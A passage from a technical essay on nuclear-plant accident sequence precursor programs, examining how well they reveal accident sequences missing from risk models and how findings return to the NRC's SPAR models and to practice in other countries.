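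These reasons apply better to small faults than to large ones. A general allowance for common-cause failure usually covers similar machines within one system. It would not have linked Point Beach's feedwater pumps to its relief valves through the air supply, or Cook's steam pipes to its cooling pumps. Repairing a fault also does not remove the reason it was left out of the model. Point Beach had corrected its understanding of one way to lose every backup feedwater pump, and 11 months later it discovered another in the same recirculation lines.

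## Which missing sequences a precursor program can detect

Plant events can reveal a missing accident sequence only if an early stage of it occurs somewhere, someone reports it, and an analyst recognizes that the model omits the sequence. The unmodeled precursors already identified met all three conditions. The absence of further unmodeled precursors is evidence against other omissions only to the extent that such omissions would have been likely to meet the same conditions.

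### The chance of a sighting

Suppose that a disturbance happens at a constant average rate and that each occurrence is independent of the others. The chance of at least one sighting is then

P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure).

Exposure is the amount of operation over which analysts count events. Ninety-five reactors, roughly the size of the American fleet, accumulate 950 reactor-years in a decade. If a missing sequence starts with a disturbance that happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing that disturbance during the decade is

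1 − exp(−0.95) ≈ 0.61.

A one-step accident, which destroys the core with no intermediate stage, is much harder to detect in advance. If such accidents occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one in 950 reactor-years is about 0.01, and the first one seen would already have destroyed a core.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) do a similar calculation in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* for the world's reactors, which had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. If the CDF had been 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of no core damage would have been 86 per cent. But five commercial reactors suffered core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That gives a historical average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The interval is probably too narrow, since three of the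 five cases had the same cause. Even this much experience would probably not reveal a missing sequence with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

Omissions that add the same risk can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Each hypothetical sequence below would add 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to CDF, enough to double the average in the IPEs and therefore be significant by the Lewis group's standard.

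| How often the first stage occurs, per reactor-year | Chance of core damage once it has | Chance of seeing the first stage in 950 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.006 | more than 0.999 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.06 |

A precursor program is best at detecting sequences that plants usually survive. The fewer defenses a plant has after the first stage of a sequence, the less warning the program is likely to give for the same amount of risk.

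These figures assume that every occurrence reaches an analyst who understands it. If operators report half of the occurrences and analysts recognize half of those, the effective rate falls to a quarter of the actual rate, and the 0.61 in the table becomes 0.21. Both problems affected the 1982 study. Its analysts overlooked some reports, and others, like the one on Davis-Besse, lacked important facts.

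The calculation also pools all the reactors, which assumes that the disturbance could happen at any of them. If only two reactors have the fault, only their 20 reactor-years count, and the chance of seeing a once-in-1,000-years disturbance is 2 per cent. Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards. That argument is reasonable for relief valves that stick open, but not for something like Oconee's fire main, which was dangerous because of the particular building it ran through.

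### Faults that lie undiscovered

Most precursors are faults that someone found before any accident sequence started. According to Reyes, degraded conditions made up 68 per cent of precursors in fiscal years 1993 to 2004. For these, the rate in the formula is how often people look in the right place. An inspector can find a blocked pipe that the plant would have needed only once in 10,000 years, so inspections can reveal omissions that would almost never show up as initiating events.

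But a degraded condition can go undiscovered for decades. Half of the degraded-condition precursors found in fiscal years 1997 to 2004 had begun before fiscal 1997, and 45 per cent of the total had begun before fiscal 1993. At Palisades, in Michigan, smoke detectors had been in the wrong places for more than 29 years. At Surry, in Virginia, staff recognized in November 2003 that a fire in the emergency switchgear could cut off cooling to the seals of the main coolant pumps. The plant had been exposed to that danger for more than 30 years.

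More than half of these old faults turned up at two sites, Oconee and D.C. Cook. Those sites may have had more faults, or people may have searched those plants more thoroughly. If more thorough searching explains the difference, other plants probably still contained similar faults, and their shorter lists of precursors were not evidence of better risk models.

A decade of inspections without surprises is weak evidence that no hard-to-find faults exist. If inspections have a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of going undetected for ten years. The record for any year is also provisional, because a fault discovered later can add risk to years that the staff have already counted. For this reason, Reyes warned against using the integrated index to follow trends.

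### Estimating what is still unseen

The formula needs a rate, and nobody knows the rate of an event that nobody has thought of. Statisticians have a way around this, the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

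Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why the estimator works. Removing one observation from the sample leaves no others of its kind only if that kind had appeared exactly once. The share of such observations is therefore how often an observation would have been of a new kind, given all the others.

The 23 entries on the NRC's 2005 list of unmodeled precursors can serve as a small example. The result depends on what counts as a kind:

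| Sorting rule | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next entry is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cause, such as debris in the water supply, or design and component faults | 6 | 2 | 2/23 ≈ 9% |
| Particular mechanism, such as cracked nozzles or air in a suction pipe | 14 | 10 | 10/23 ≈ 43% |
| Exact fault at a particular plant | 23 | 23 | 23/23 = 100% |

The same list gives 9, 43 or 100 per cent, depending on how broadly the entries are grouped. An analyst could make the models look nearly complete by choosing the broad causes, or far from complete by choosing the exact faults. The middle row seems the most useful for someone revising a PRA, since a modeler who knows about one steam pipe can look for others, but another analyst might reasonably sort the entries into ten mechanisms or 18.

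The estimate also assumes that observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Plant events violate both assumptions. The 2003 blackout alone caused eight precursors, and cracked nozzles appeared at one reactor after another over about two years. The distribution also changes because operators repair the faults they find. If every kind of fault disappeared after its first appearance, every later event would be of a new kind, and the estimate would stay at 100 per cent even as events became rarer. A change in the screening rules can also introduce new kinds of precursor when nothing has changed at the plants.

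Even a perfect estimate of the share of events that are of a new kind would not give their share of the risk, which is what completeness concerns. A new kind that accounts for one event in 100 could contribute most of the risk.

The method fits software testing better. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. Each behavior counts as a species, and the estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has yet appeared, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause one, because an error would be a new behavior. With a million inputs and ten species each seen once, that limit is 1 in 100,000, but with 23 plant events it is too high to be useful.

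*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to machine learning by estimating how much of the probability in actual use belongs to situations with fewer than a set number of examples in the data. One test divided the same 1,533 short motion-sensor recordings of two people into 14, then 44, then 78 kinds of situation, and the estimated blind spot grew each time. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability fell in situations with fewer than five examples. That figure excludes unseen situations, because it was calculated from the observed proportions, which give zero weight to a situation that never occurred in the data. The paper also proposes weighting each situation by its consequences, which would address the difference between events and risk, but someone would have to supply weights for situations that nobody has imagined.

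Engineers who test automated vehicles have a similar problem. Under SOTIF, a safety standard for driving systems, they must judge whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this residual risk. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) accept that one can always find another type of scenario in real traffic. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) still list how to estimate residual risk and when to stop testing among the field's open questions.

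Missing sequences are also hard to find if the missing probability is spread over very many rare events. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards could then cost too much to be feasible. The same problem can arise with nuclear plants. Suppose that a group of models lacks one sequence whose first stage occurs once in 100 reactor-years. Operators will almost certainly see that stage within a decade in which their plants accumulate 950 reactor-years, and analysts can then add the sequence. Suppose instead that the models lack 100 sequences, whose first stages each occur once in 10,000 reactor-years. The initial rate of surprises is the same, but operators see the first stages of only about nine sequences in the first decade and about eight more in the next. Adding each sequence to the models as it is discovered therefore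 barely reduces the rate of surprises.

The American record looks more like the case with many rare sequences. The share of unmodeled precursors did not fall over time, and Wheatley and colleagues cite a share of 30 per cent for 2000 to 2010 from a later NRC status paper. But changes in what the program analyzed affected these shares, so they are only weak evidence of how many missing sequences remain.

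### How scoring and screening favor the model

A program that scores events with a risk model can miss errors in that model. Suppose that a degraded condition leaves two paths to core damage. The model contains one, which adds a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and lacks the other, which adds 10⁻³. The true ΔCDP is about 10⁻³, enough for a significant precursor, but the model gives 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program leaves the event off its list. It would do so even if the missing path had a probability of 0.1, because the score depends only on the path in the model. An analyst who notices the gap can extend the model, but a low score gives analysts no reason to look for one.

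Rancho Seco escaped this trap only because the event also involved a loss of feedwater.

Screening rules can have the same effect before anyone calculates a score. When the NRC staff applied the rules from before fiscal 2001 to the precursors of fiscal years 1997 to 2004, 23 precursors, or roughly one in five, dropped out. The older rules had excluded many of the fires, floods and pipe breaks that the plants' models were also most likely to lack, and the program had not yet begun to include inspection findings.

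Until the mid-1990s the analysts also set aside events that they found too difficult. They classed about 25 per cent of the events in the program's database for 1969 to 1994 as potentially significant but "impractical to analyze". According to Reyes, they did this either because they lacked information or because they could not reasonably represent the event in a PRA with the detail and resources they had. Events of the second kind are hard to rank as precursors, but they are some of the best available evidence that a model is incomplete. Reyes does not separate the two reasons, so the whole 25 per cent cannot be taken as missing sequences.

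From 1995 to late 2004, the staff put only two events in this category. They had begun to visit plants, use information from inspectors, ask experts for estimates, and extend the models when an event did not fit them. This was an improvement, but an event that would once have stood out in a separate category now gets an ordinary score.

These practices can remove evidence against a model but cannot make a sequence falsely appear to be missing from it. The count of unmodeled precursors is therefore better read as a minimum, apart from disputes over what "explicitly modeled" means.

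### Fukushima as a test

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami flooded two neighboring plants on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi suffered core damage. At Fukushima Daini, one of the four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept control. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near miss, and a precursor program would give it a high score. But the near miss at Daini could not have served as a warning for Daiichi, because the same tsunami struck both plants.

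The accident also shows how badly a sum of precursor scores can understate the risk. Wheatley and colleagues estimated CDFs for several regions from past events. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the events of 2011 contribute 1.2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, and everything else contributes about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Without the 2011 events, the estimate would have been about a tenth as large, similar to those for the United States and western Europe. These figures are rough because the scores for events outside the United States were converted from international severity ratings, not calculated with plant models. The smaller estimate also includes a 2007 event at Japan's Kashiwazaki plant, which, like the tsunami, came from outside the plant and exceeded what the designers had allowed for.

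Wheatley and colleagues write that forerunner events exist for all major accidents, but they do not identify an earlier flood as Fukushima's forerunner or say whether anyone had scored one before 2011. The paper does not establish, then, whether precursor analysts overlooked an available warning. Wheatley and colleagues concede that their method may not fully capture rare accidents more severe than a plant's design allows for.

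Floods are hard to detect in advance for a program that scores equipment failures. A wave that stops half a meter below the top of a sea wall causes no equipment failure and may leave nothing to report, but one that rises half a meter above the wall can reach the diesels, switchgear and pumps together. The plant's record can look perfect until the day of the accident because the relevant precursors are high waves along the coast, which don't appear in any list of equipment failures. By contrast, the early stage of the Three Mile Island accident had already been visible at Davis-Besse, where a valve stuck.

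The American program would also have had trouble scoring a flood. In 2005 the NRC had 72 SPAR models for reactors running at power, but it had added fires, floods and earthquakes to the models for only five plants. For most other plants, an analyst would have had to build the flood sequence before scoring it.

### Is partial detection good enough?

Supporters of precursor analysis can accept all of this and still argue that relying on modelers to review their own work is worse. Plant events can reveal sequences that the modelers never thought of and so could not check for. Wheatley and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a list of sequences complete, but they count finding overlooked safety issues among the established uses of precursor analysis. The National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, reviewed such programs in 2004 and, according to Reyes, held up the NRC's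 program as an example for other agencies.

The record supports this argument. The modelers at Point Beach and D.C. Cook had missed very large dangers. But most of the unmodeled faults came to light through inspections and design checks, which reviewed the plant rather than the model and might have happened without a precursor program. The program added a calculation of how much each fault mattered and, for about a decade, a check of whether the plant's model had contained it. After a repair, the operator has no pressing need to check the model, and the same gap can remain in the models of other plants.

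## How findings return to the models, and where the loop stays open

When a precursor exposes a gap in a plant's risk model, the operator usually fixes the plant first, for example by replacing a valve or protecting a pump, and this removes the hazard. Correcting the model, or looking for the same gap at other plants, takes separate decisions by different people, and few of those decisions are compulsory.

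### Who has to act

| Response to the gap | Who decides | What obliges them |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the plant | The operator | The plant's operating rules and NRC inspections |
| Change the NRC's SPAR model | NRC staff | An internal directive to feed lessons back to the agency's models |
| Develop a new analysis method | NRC staff | Nothing, though they may be unable to score the event without it |
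| Act across many plants | The NRC | Nothing automatic |
| Revise the operator's own PRA | The operator | Nothing in the precursor program |

Repairs are enforced most strongly. A plant's operating rules limit how long a safety system can be out of service, and an operator that can't restore it in time generally has to shut the reactor down.

The NRC's directive on operating experience requires feedback to the agency's own risk models. In its 2024 program description, the NRC therefore lists improving the SPAR models as an objective of the precursor program, and gives common-cause failures, support systems, recovery by operators and alternative ways to succeed as examples of what analysts might correct. Adding a common-cause failure or a support system usually raises the calculated risk, while adding a recovery action or another way to cool the core lowers it. Such corrections can improve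 a model without revealing a missing accident sequence.

The directive does not extend to the operators' PRAs. The NRC sends each finished precursor analysis to the plant's operator "for consideration" in its operating experience program, but the operator can consider it without changing its PRA. If a detailed analysis ends below the threshold, the NRC publishes it but does not send it to the operator. This matters for completeness because the score can be low because an accident path is missing from the model.

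Some duties to review operating experience come from outside the program. The American industry's PRA standard calls for checking a model's list of initiating events against that experience. Such a check could easily miss the many unmodeled precursors that involved a familiar initiating event and an unnoticed connection between systems. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, lets operators relax the treatment of equipment that contributes little to risk. Operators that use it must review plant and industry experience at least once every two refueling outages and update their PRAs as appropriate. Neither duty requires an operator to show that its model now contains a particular precursor.

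New analysis methods tend to spread. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008), most of the methods used in detailed risk evaluations of inspection findings came from the precursor program. In 2005 the staff were field-testing another method, a procedure for collecting expert estimates when failures were too rare to estimate from counts.

### From two sets of event trees to 72 models

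The SPAR models grew out of the two sets of simplified event trees that precursor analysts used in the early 1980s. By 2004 the NRC had 72 third-generation models covering all the operating plants. Each linked a standard set of event trees to fault trees for a particular plant's systems, so analysts could now trace a failure of backup feedwater to that plant's pumps and valves. The fault trees were still less detailed than the operators' own. NRC staff took every model to the plant it described and reviewed it with the operator's PRA specialists.

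Those visits produced the benchmark in which the SPAR models captured 80 to 85 per cent of the core damage frequency in the operators' models. A year later Reyes described the result differently, writing that the two frequencies differed by no more than 15 to 20 per cent. These are different claims. Suppose that an operator's model has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, made up as follows:

| Initiating event | Operator's model | SPAR model A | SPAR model B |
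|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of feedwater | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of instrument air | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ | missing | missing |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Model A captures 84 per cent of the operator's figure. Model B lacks the same sequence but matches the figure exactly because it overestimates the risk from grid losses, so it would look perfect in a comparison of totals.

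The staff then made a more detailed comparison. By October 2005 they had compared the SPAR models of 61 plants with the operators' PRAs cut set by cut set, after similar work at 11 pilot plants. This method can reveal a sequence missing from one model but not one missing from both, and correcting each SPAR model to agree with the operator's PRA makes shared omissions more likely.

Reyes says the corrections made in that round came from visits to plants, reviews at the pilot plants, and feedback from people who used the models. Precursor analysts were among those users, so their findings could enter the models through that feedback, but he doesn't report how many did.

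### The slow addition of known gaps

In 1999 a group drawn from the NRC offices that used the SPAR models took over coordinating their development. Its plan of August 2000 went beyond initiating events inside a plant running at full power. It also covered reactors that were shut down or at low power, external hazards, and large early releases of radioactive material after core damage. (The NRC counted fires and floods inside the plant as external hazards too.)

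The staff had finished interim shutdown models for ten plants by late 2004 and had added only one more by October 2005. At that point, only five plants had models that covered fires, floods and earthquakes. Every SPAR model included earthquakes by December 2017, more than 17 years after the plan, and high winds were added in 2020. In July 2024, most of the models still lacked internal fires, internal floods or both.

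The staff had already listed these gaps in 2000, so they didn't need a precursor to find them. Filling them took money, plant information and people able to build the models. In the meantime, analysts built a special model when an event involved a fire, flood, earthquake or tornado. That was enough to score the event, but the next analyst with a similar problem elsewhere might have had to build another model.

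The work also depended heavily on one contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory. On 28 September 2005, the NRC's lawyers reported concerns about an organizational conflict of interest involving the laboratory's work on the SPAR models and other projects. Reyes did not explain what the conflict was, but the staff's plans for more shutdown and external-hazard models were on hold until the issue was resolved.

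### Numbers return more easily than sequences

Operating experience changes the probabilities in a SPAR model much more routinely than it changes the model's structure. The NRC uses LERs and an industry database of equipment failures to estimate how often initiating events happen and how often components fail. As of 2008, it updated these estimates every year, along with common-cause failure estimates for 42 kinds of component. Staff could load the new figures into all 72 models at once, using an automated process developed in 2005.

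A diesel generator failure can therefore feed directly back into the models. It adds one to a count, which slightly changes the estimated probability of failure, and every model that includes a diesel generator can use the new figure. If the finding is that a steam pipe runs past a row of pumps, someone must first decide that the connection between the pipe and the pumps belongs in the model, then draw the new branches, estimate their probabilities, and find out which other plants have a similar layout. A model can therefore have excellent current data and still omit an important sequence.

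### A wider search produces a higher count

Around 2000, the program widened its search to cover inspection findings and every degraded condition, including fire, flood and pipe-break hazards. The number of precursors rose soon afterward, and in 2005 the staff investigated why. They compared fiscal years 1997 to 2004 on equal terms by setting aside the 23 precursors that the old rules would have excluded. An upward trend remained, and it disappeared only when they also removed all losses of grid power and the cases of cracked reactor nozzles. The wider search therefore explained part of the rise, and these two clusters of real events explained much of the rest.

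The effect was strongest among the least serious precursors, those scoring between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Reyes attributed the increase in that group to 20 precursors from the wider search and three from the 2003 blackout. Over the same 12 years, precursors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ became less common.

The count can also change when the models change. Analysts have included earthquakes in the score of every degraded condition since 2018, and high winds since 2020. Suppose a failed pump adds 8 × 10⁻⁷ through events inside the plant and 4 × 10⁻⁷ through earthquakes. It would have stayed below the threshold in 2015, but today its score would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and it would count as a precursor.

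This creates an awkward incentive, because the NRC uses precursor trends as one of its measures of industry safety. If its analysts get better at recognizing precursors, the industry can appear to be getting worse. The staff handled this well in 2005 by publishing the reason for the increase and the size of the adjustment, since the annual counts alone could easily have misled readers.

### From the 2003 blackout to a revised model

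The best-documented path from an event to a model change begins on 14 August 2003, when the blackout in the northeastern United States cut grid power to nine nuclear plants. Eight of these losses counted as precursors. The ninth, at Davis-Besse, which had been shut down for a long time, scored below the threshold.

The staff finished preliminary analyses of all eight within four months of receiving the LERs. Operators have 60 days to file those reports, so the analyses were done by about February 2004. The NRC used the results in an action plan on the reliability of the electrical grid. Before the summers of 2004 and 2005, it inspected plants for compliance with existing rules and warned operators about the importance of the grid.

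In October 2005, 26 months after the blackout, Reyes reported that every SPAR model had a new module for losses of grid power and for station blackout, in which a plant loses its emergency power as well. The staff had used the improved models in their grid work to evaluate the risk of station blackout.

These dates don't prove that the blackout caused the revision. Reyes connects the new module with the grid work but doesn't say why the staff began it, and they might have revised this part of the models anyway. The blackout also wasn't an unmodeled precursor, since every plant's model already included a loss of grid power. The case shows that the NRC could change all its models within about two years when the problem was familiar, affected many plants at once and had the agency's attention.

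The Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin comes closer to showing a missing sequence entering a model. In 2001 it had a precursor that its own model did not contain, in which an oil fire could have involved a backup feedwater pump. The NRC began adding fires and other external hazards to its SPAR models in July 2004, and Kewaunee was among the first five plants it completed, by October 2005. But Reyes does not give the precursor as the reason for choosing Kewaunee, or say whether the new model includes that fire. The NRC changed its own model, and he reports no matching change to the operator's PRA.

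### The slowest cases

By 2004 the program was working through a backlog. Since the previous status report, in March 2003, the staff had screened more than 700 LERs from fiscal years 2001 to 2004. They selected 148 events for analysis and finished 119, of which 40 were precursors. They aimed to finish each analysis within 4 to 12 months of the event or discovery, but allowed more time for first-of-a-kind cases that needed a new model or method. Historically, there had been about two such cases a year.

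Those two cases a year are the most likely to show that a model lacks something, so the evidence about completeness tends to arrive last. The first of the cracked-nozzle cases, for example, came from Oconee 1 in December 2000. In October 2005 the staff still had no final score for how much risk the cracks had added, because they were still working out how quickly such cracks could lead to failure.

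The staff reduced the backlog partly by dropping formal peer review for low-risk precursors when their result roughly agreed with the inspectors' evaluation. Reyes reported in 2004 that about 70 per cent of recent precursor analyses had avoided additional review in this way, which saved four to five months on each. This freed analysts for difficult cases, but fewer people looked at each routine event and could notice if it fitted the model badly.

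Analysts now finish simple cases quickly. After the transformer fire at Waterford on 21 March 2024, the operator issued its LER on 16 May, and the precursor analyst completed the evaluation on 3 July. The fire was easy to model as a trip with a partial loss of grid power, so this timeline is a poor guide to how long an unfamiliar event would take.

A gap in the model can also go unnoticed when a precursor comes from an inspection result, as about half did from 2015 to 2024. Once the precursor analyst accepts the inspection color as the score, nobody has to ask whether the model was missing something. However, the NRC's regional analysts use the same SPAR models and can report problems with them, and in 2005 Reyes credited them with helping the precursor staff.

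### Who records that a gap is closed?

The 2004 and 2005 lists of unmodeled precursors began such a record. A second list, showing which models had since changed and which operators had decided no change was necessary, would have completed it. Reyes published no such list in either year, and the NRC's 2024 program description includes no procedure for keeping one.

Some changes that analysts make to a model, such as marking a diesel generator as failed, apply only to the event being analyzed and should be undone afterward. Other changes, such as adding a missing connection between two systems, may belong in the model permanently. Although analysts document their assumptions for each event, the 2024 description has no step for deciding which additions to keep, or for checking other plants' models for the same omission.

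The NRC's public database doesn't appear to fill the gap. The NRC's partial list of search fields includes the plant, the initiating event, the affected equipment and the duration of the fault, but not whether the plant's model contained the event. The database links to the final analyses, so a researcher with access to the operators' PRAs could repeat the 2004 check, one precursor at a time.

The NRC may track some of these changes internally. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether someone corrected a model, an operator considered it and left it alone, or nobody checked it.

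### The program's position in 2026

The precursor program began in an NRC office set up to analyze operating data. In 1998 the commissioners approved the program's transfer to the research office, where it remains. They wanted the analysis of events to stay independent of licensing, and they told the research office not to spend scarce resources on incidents that were not significant for risk. That instruction is sensible for a program that ranks events, but it is hard to apply to an unfamiliar event, whose significance may be unclear until someone has extended the model.

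The program's stated purpose has changed again since then. In 2008 its objectives still included a partial check on the main accident scenarios in PRAs. The 2024 objectives omit that check, though they include improving the SPAR models and giving insights into PRA standards. In 2008 reviewers were also still instructed to select any event that nobody had predicted or that had unfolded differently from the plant's design basis. By 2024 that criterion was no longer on the screening list.

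The NRC released the program's annual report for 2025 on 16 June 2026. An article quoted on an industry forum, NukeWorker's *The transformation of the NRC*, reports that the agency lost more than 500 employees in 2025, including senior technical experts. It links the turnover to a law and an executive order, and describes a shift toward deploying reactors quickly. The figure is secondhand and covers the whole agency, so it doesn't show whether the precursor program lost anyone. A loss of experienced staff would matter particularly to this program because it relies on their judgment to notice events that its other criteria would miss and to model the few that nobody has analyzed before.

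## Precursor programs in other countries and industries

When an event doesn't fit the risk model, analysts can extend the model for that one case, set the event aside, or record that the model has a gap. The American program has done all three at different times. According to Sattison's yearly counts, its analysts scored 162 precursors from 1988 to 1993 and set aside 223 other events as impractical to analyze. From 1994 to 1997 they also listed 22 "interesting" events. Most of these did not count as precursors, but they showed unusual ways core cooling could fail.

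Nuclear organizations in other countries mostly calculate scores much as the NRC does, but they differ in how they handle events missing from their models. Methods vary more in other industries, and some programs don't place individual events in a model.

### The international guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Precursor Analyses* (2004) describes the method, which combines a traditional investigation of an event's root causes with a calculation using the plant's PRA. ETSON, a network of European organizations that give nuclear regulators technical advice, repeats the agency's steps in its *Technical Safety Assessment Guide Event Review and Precursor Analysis* (2013).

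The steps are much like the NRC's, from establishing what happened to recalculating the probability of core damage and adding possible recovery actions. At the end, the analyst also asks what the same event would have led to under different conditions.

When relating the event to the PRA, the analyst must check whether the model is adequate and revise or extend it if not. The possible changes ETSON mentions are adding a missing accident sequence, adding a missing way for a component to fail, and restoring a sequence that the modelers had considered but dropped.

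The guide's expected results include a list of significant events, their causes, any trends and an evaluation of the repairs, but no record of what the model lacked. An analyst could follow every step, extend the model to score one event, and leave the plant's own PRA unchanged. ETSON also recommends that regulators and operators compare their lists of precursors and explain the differences, which could reveal a gap in one side's model.

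Organizations can follow the same steps and get different scores. French, German and Japanese organizations once analyzed the same event independently and got very different results. They had used different models and made different assumptions about how badly the equipment was impaired and for how long.

### Three gaps in German models

In Germany, the technical organization GRS published a first precursor study in 1985 and began continuous analysis for the federal regulator in 1997. *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses*, by Babst, Gänssmantel and Wielenberg, describes GRS's practice as of 2016. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023.

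GRS used the same basic threshold as the NRC, 10⁻⁶, but its scores tended to be higher because it gave no credit for the last-resort measures that staff would have to start by hand. GRS also counted a long-lasting fault over its whole duration, while the NRC usually counted no more than one year. If a fault added 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the score and went unnoticed for ten years, GRS would score it at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and call it a precursor. The NRC would score it at 4 × 10⁻⁷, below the threshold. Babst and colleagues warn that totals over many years can mislead readers who compare them with an annual core damage frequency.

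GRS screened events partly by whether the available models and methods could sensibly assess them. This criterion could exclude the events most useful for testing whether a PRA is complete. Even so, Babst and colleagues describe three cases in which GRS pursued a problem that was missing from the existing PRAs.

In the first case, a protective relay disconnected a transformer in a plant's emergency power system when the outside temperature was −18 °C. The transformer contained too little oil, and the cold weather and a light electrical load had let the oil cool to about 4 °C. Losing this transformer would also have kept a cooling-water valve closed on one of the emergency diesels, so that diesel would have started and then failed. Inspections found signs of low oil in two more transformers. Six of the plant's eight transformers of this kind were exposed to the cold.

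The analysts gave the two other suspect transformers failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the chance of losing both as well was

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Batteries would have given the staff two hours to switch to another supply by hand. The analysts put the chance that this would fail at 0.063, which gives

0.2 × 0.063 ≈ 0.013.

The plant would then have lost its main feedwater and its normal means of removing heat. The final score was 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, which implies that the remaining safety systems had about a 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, if the analysts simply multiplied the factors together.

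The PRA already included this loss of feedwater and heat removal as an initiating event, but it did not include cold weather and badly maintained transformers as a cause. Babst and colleagues note that PRAs often neglect seasonal changes in temperature. The analysts could add the scenario with reasonable effort, and they recommended further work on all eight transformers and on whether the same problem could affect several reactors at once.

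In the second case, a fire protection inspection found that builders had not filled gaps between walls and ceilings with mineral wool in the building that housed a plant's emergency feedwater equipment. In a fire, hot gas and smoke could have passed through the gaps and disabled the electronics of up to three neighboring trains. The plant's fire PRA had excluded this possibility on the assumption that the walls would work as designed.

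The operator promptly rebuilt the seals in all the gaps, which made the plant safer but meant that nobody knew how many had been defective. The analysts needed that number to score the fault, so they assumed that all the seals had been defective and got about 10⁻⁶ for one year.

Babst and colleagues see this as a general weakness of PRAs, which usually assume that passive features such as walls, seals, drains and pipe supports will work. They add that no established method exists for finding the ones whose failure would matter. In other German events, rainwater entered reactor and turbine buildings through overloaded roof drains, and smoke from a transformer fire reached a control room. *Identification of Fire Modeling Issues Based on an Analysis of Real Events* (2017), which draws on an international database of fires at nuclear plants, similarly cautions that precursor analysis may understate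 events that damage equipment in ways other than ordinary functional dependencies.

In the third case, several plants outside Germany had lost a single phase of their power supply, as Byron did in 2012, and their protective equipment had not always detected the fault. These events led GRS to find that no German PRA included such a loss. GRS judged that modeling the fault was feasible but would take considerable work, and its initial assessment was that the fault could contribute noticeably to risk.

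When an event exposed a gap in the model, GRS recommended extending the model, or at least making a trial calculation, whatever the event's score. GRS thus treated whether an event was dangerous separately from whether the model contained it. Babst and colleagues don't report what share of German precursors were unmodeled or how many operators changed their PRAs, so their examples can't be compared with the American figure of 20 per cent.

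### Who does the analysis in Switzerland, France and Belgium

Swiss rules require each plant's operator to score every reportable event with a plant-specific PRA. The operator must also report each year how the plant's risk varied over the previous year, including the effects of planned maintenance and the highest risk reached at any time. Reporting the highest risk could draw attention to events like the four-minute operator error at Watts Bar 2, which added little risk in total but may have made the risk high while it lasted.

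An operator that scores its own events can correct its PRA as soon as it finds a gap. But the people who check the model may also have built it, and outsiders would have difficulty replacing them because a PRA can be very large. The PRA of the Swiss plant at Leibstadt has 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, according to Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the plant.

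In France, the national operator, EDF, has analyzed precursors since the mid-1990s, and the government's technical experts have investigated some events separately. EDF runs large series of nearly identical reactors, so it can use standardized models. A correction or omission in one model can therefore affect the analysis of many reactors.

Around 2010, French nuclear plants reported about 450 significant events a year. Analysts chose about half for detailed study, and about half of those were suitable for precursor analysis. The rest, more than 100 events a year, deserved detailed study but could not sensibly be scored. Some involved damage to the containment, the building meant to hold in radioactive material, or weaknesses in a plant's resistance to earthquakes.

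Not all of these events show that a model is wrong. A core damage model can correctly leave out a containment leak that doesn't make core damage more likely. But such a leak could greatly increase the harm from an accident, and a program that uses only core damage probability will score it at zero. Babst and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the German method and recommend extending the method to releases of radioactive material.

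Analysts at the Belgian regulator's technical organization rely on their experience to choose events, and they add to the plant's model when necessary. Such additions are common internationally. Wheatley and colleagues report that several participants at a 2001 workshop in Brussels said they had needed to improve or extend an existing PRA to represent a particular event correctly.

### A database that works without plant models

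Wheatley and colleagues at ETH Zurich compiled a database of events to estimate the risk of nuclear power across many countries. They could not run a separate plant model for every event, so for events outside the United States they used scores converted from the International Nuclear Event Scale, which officials use to tell the public how serious an event was.

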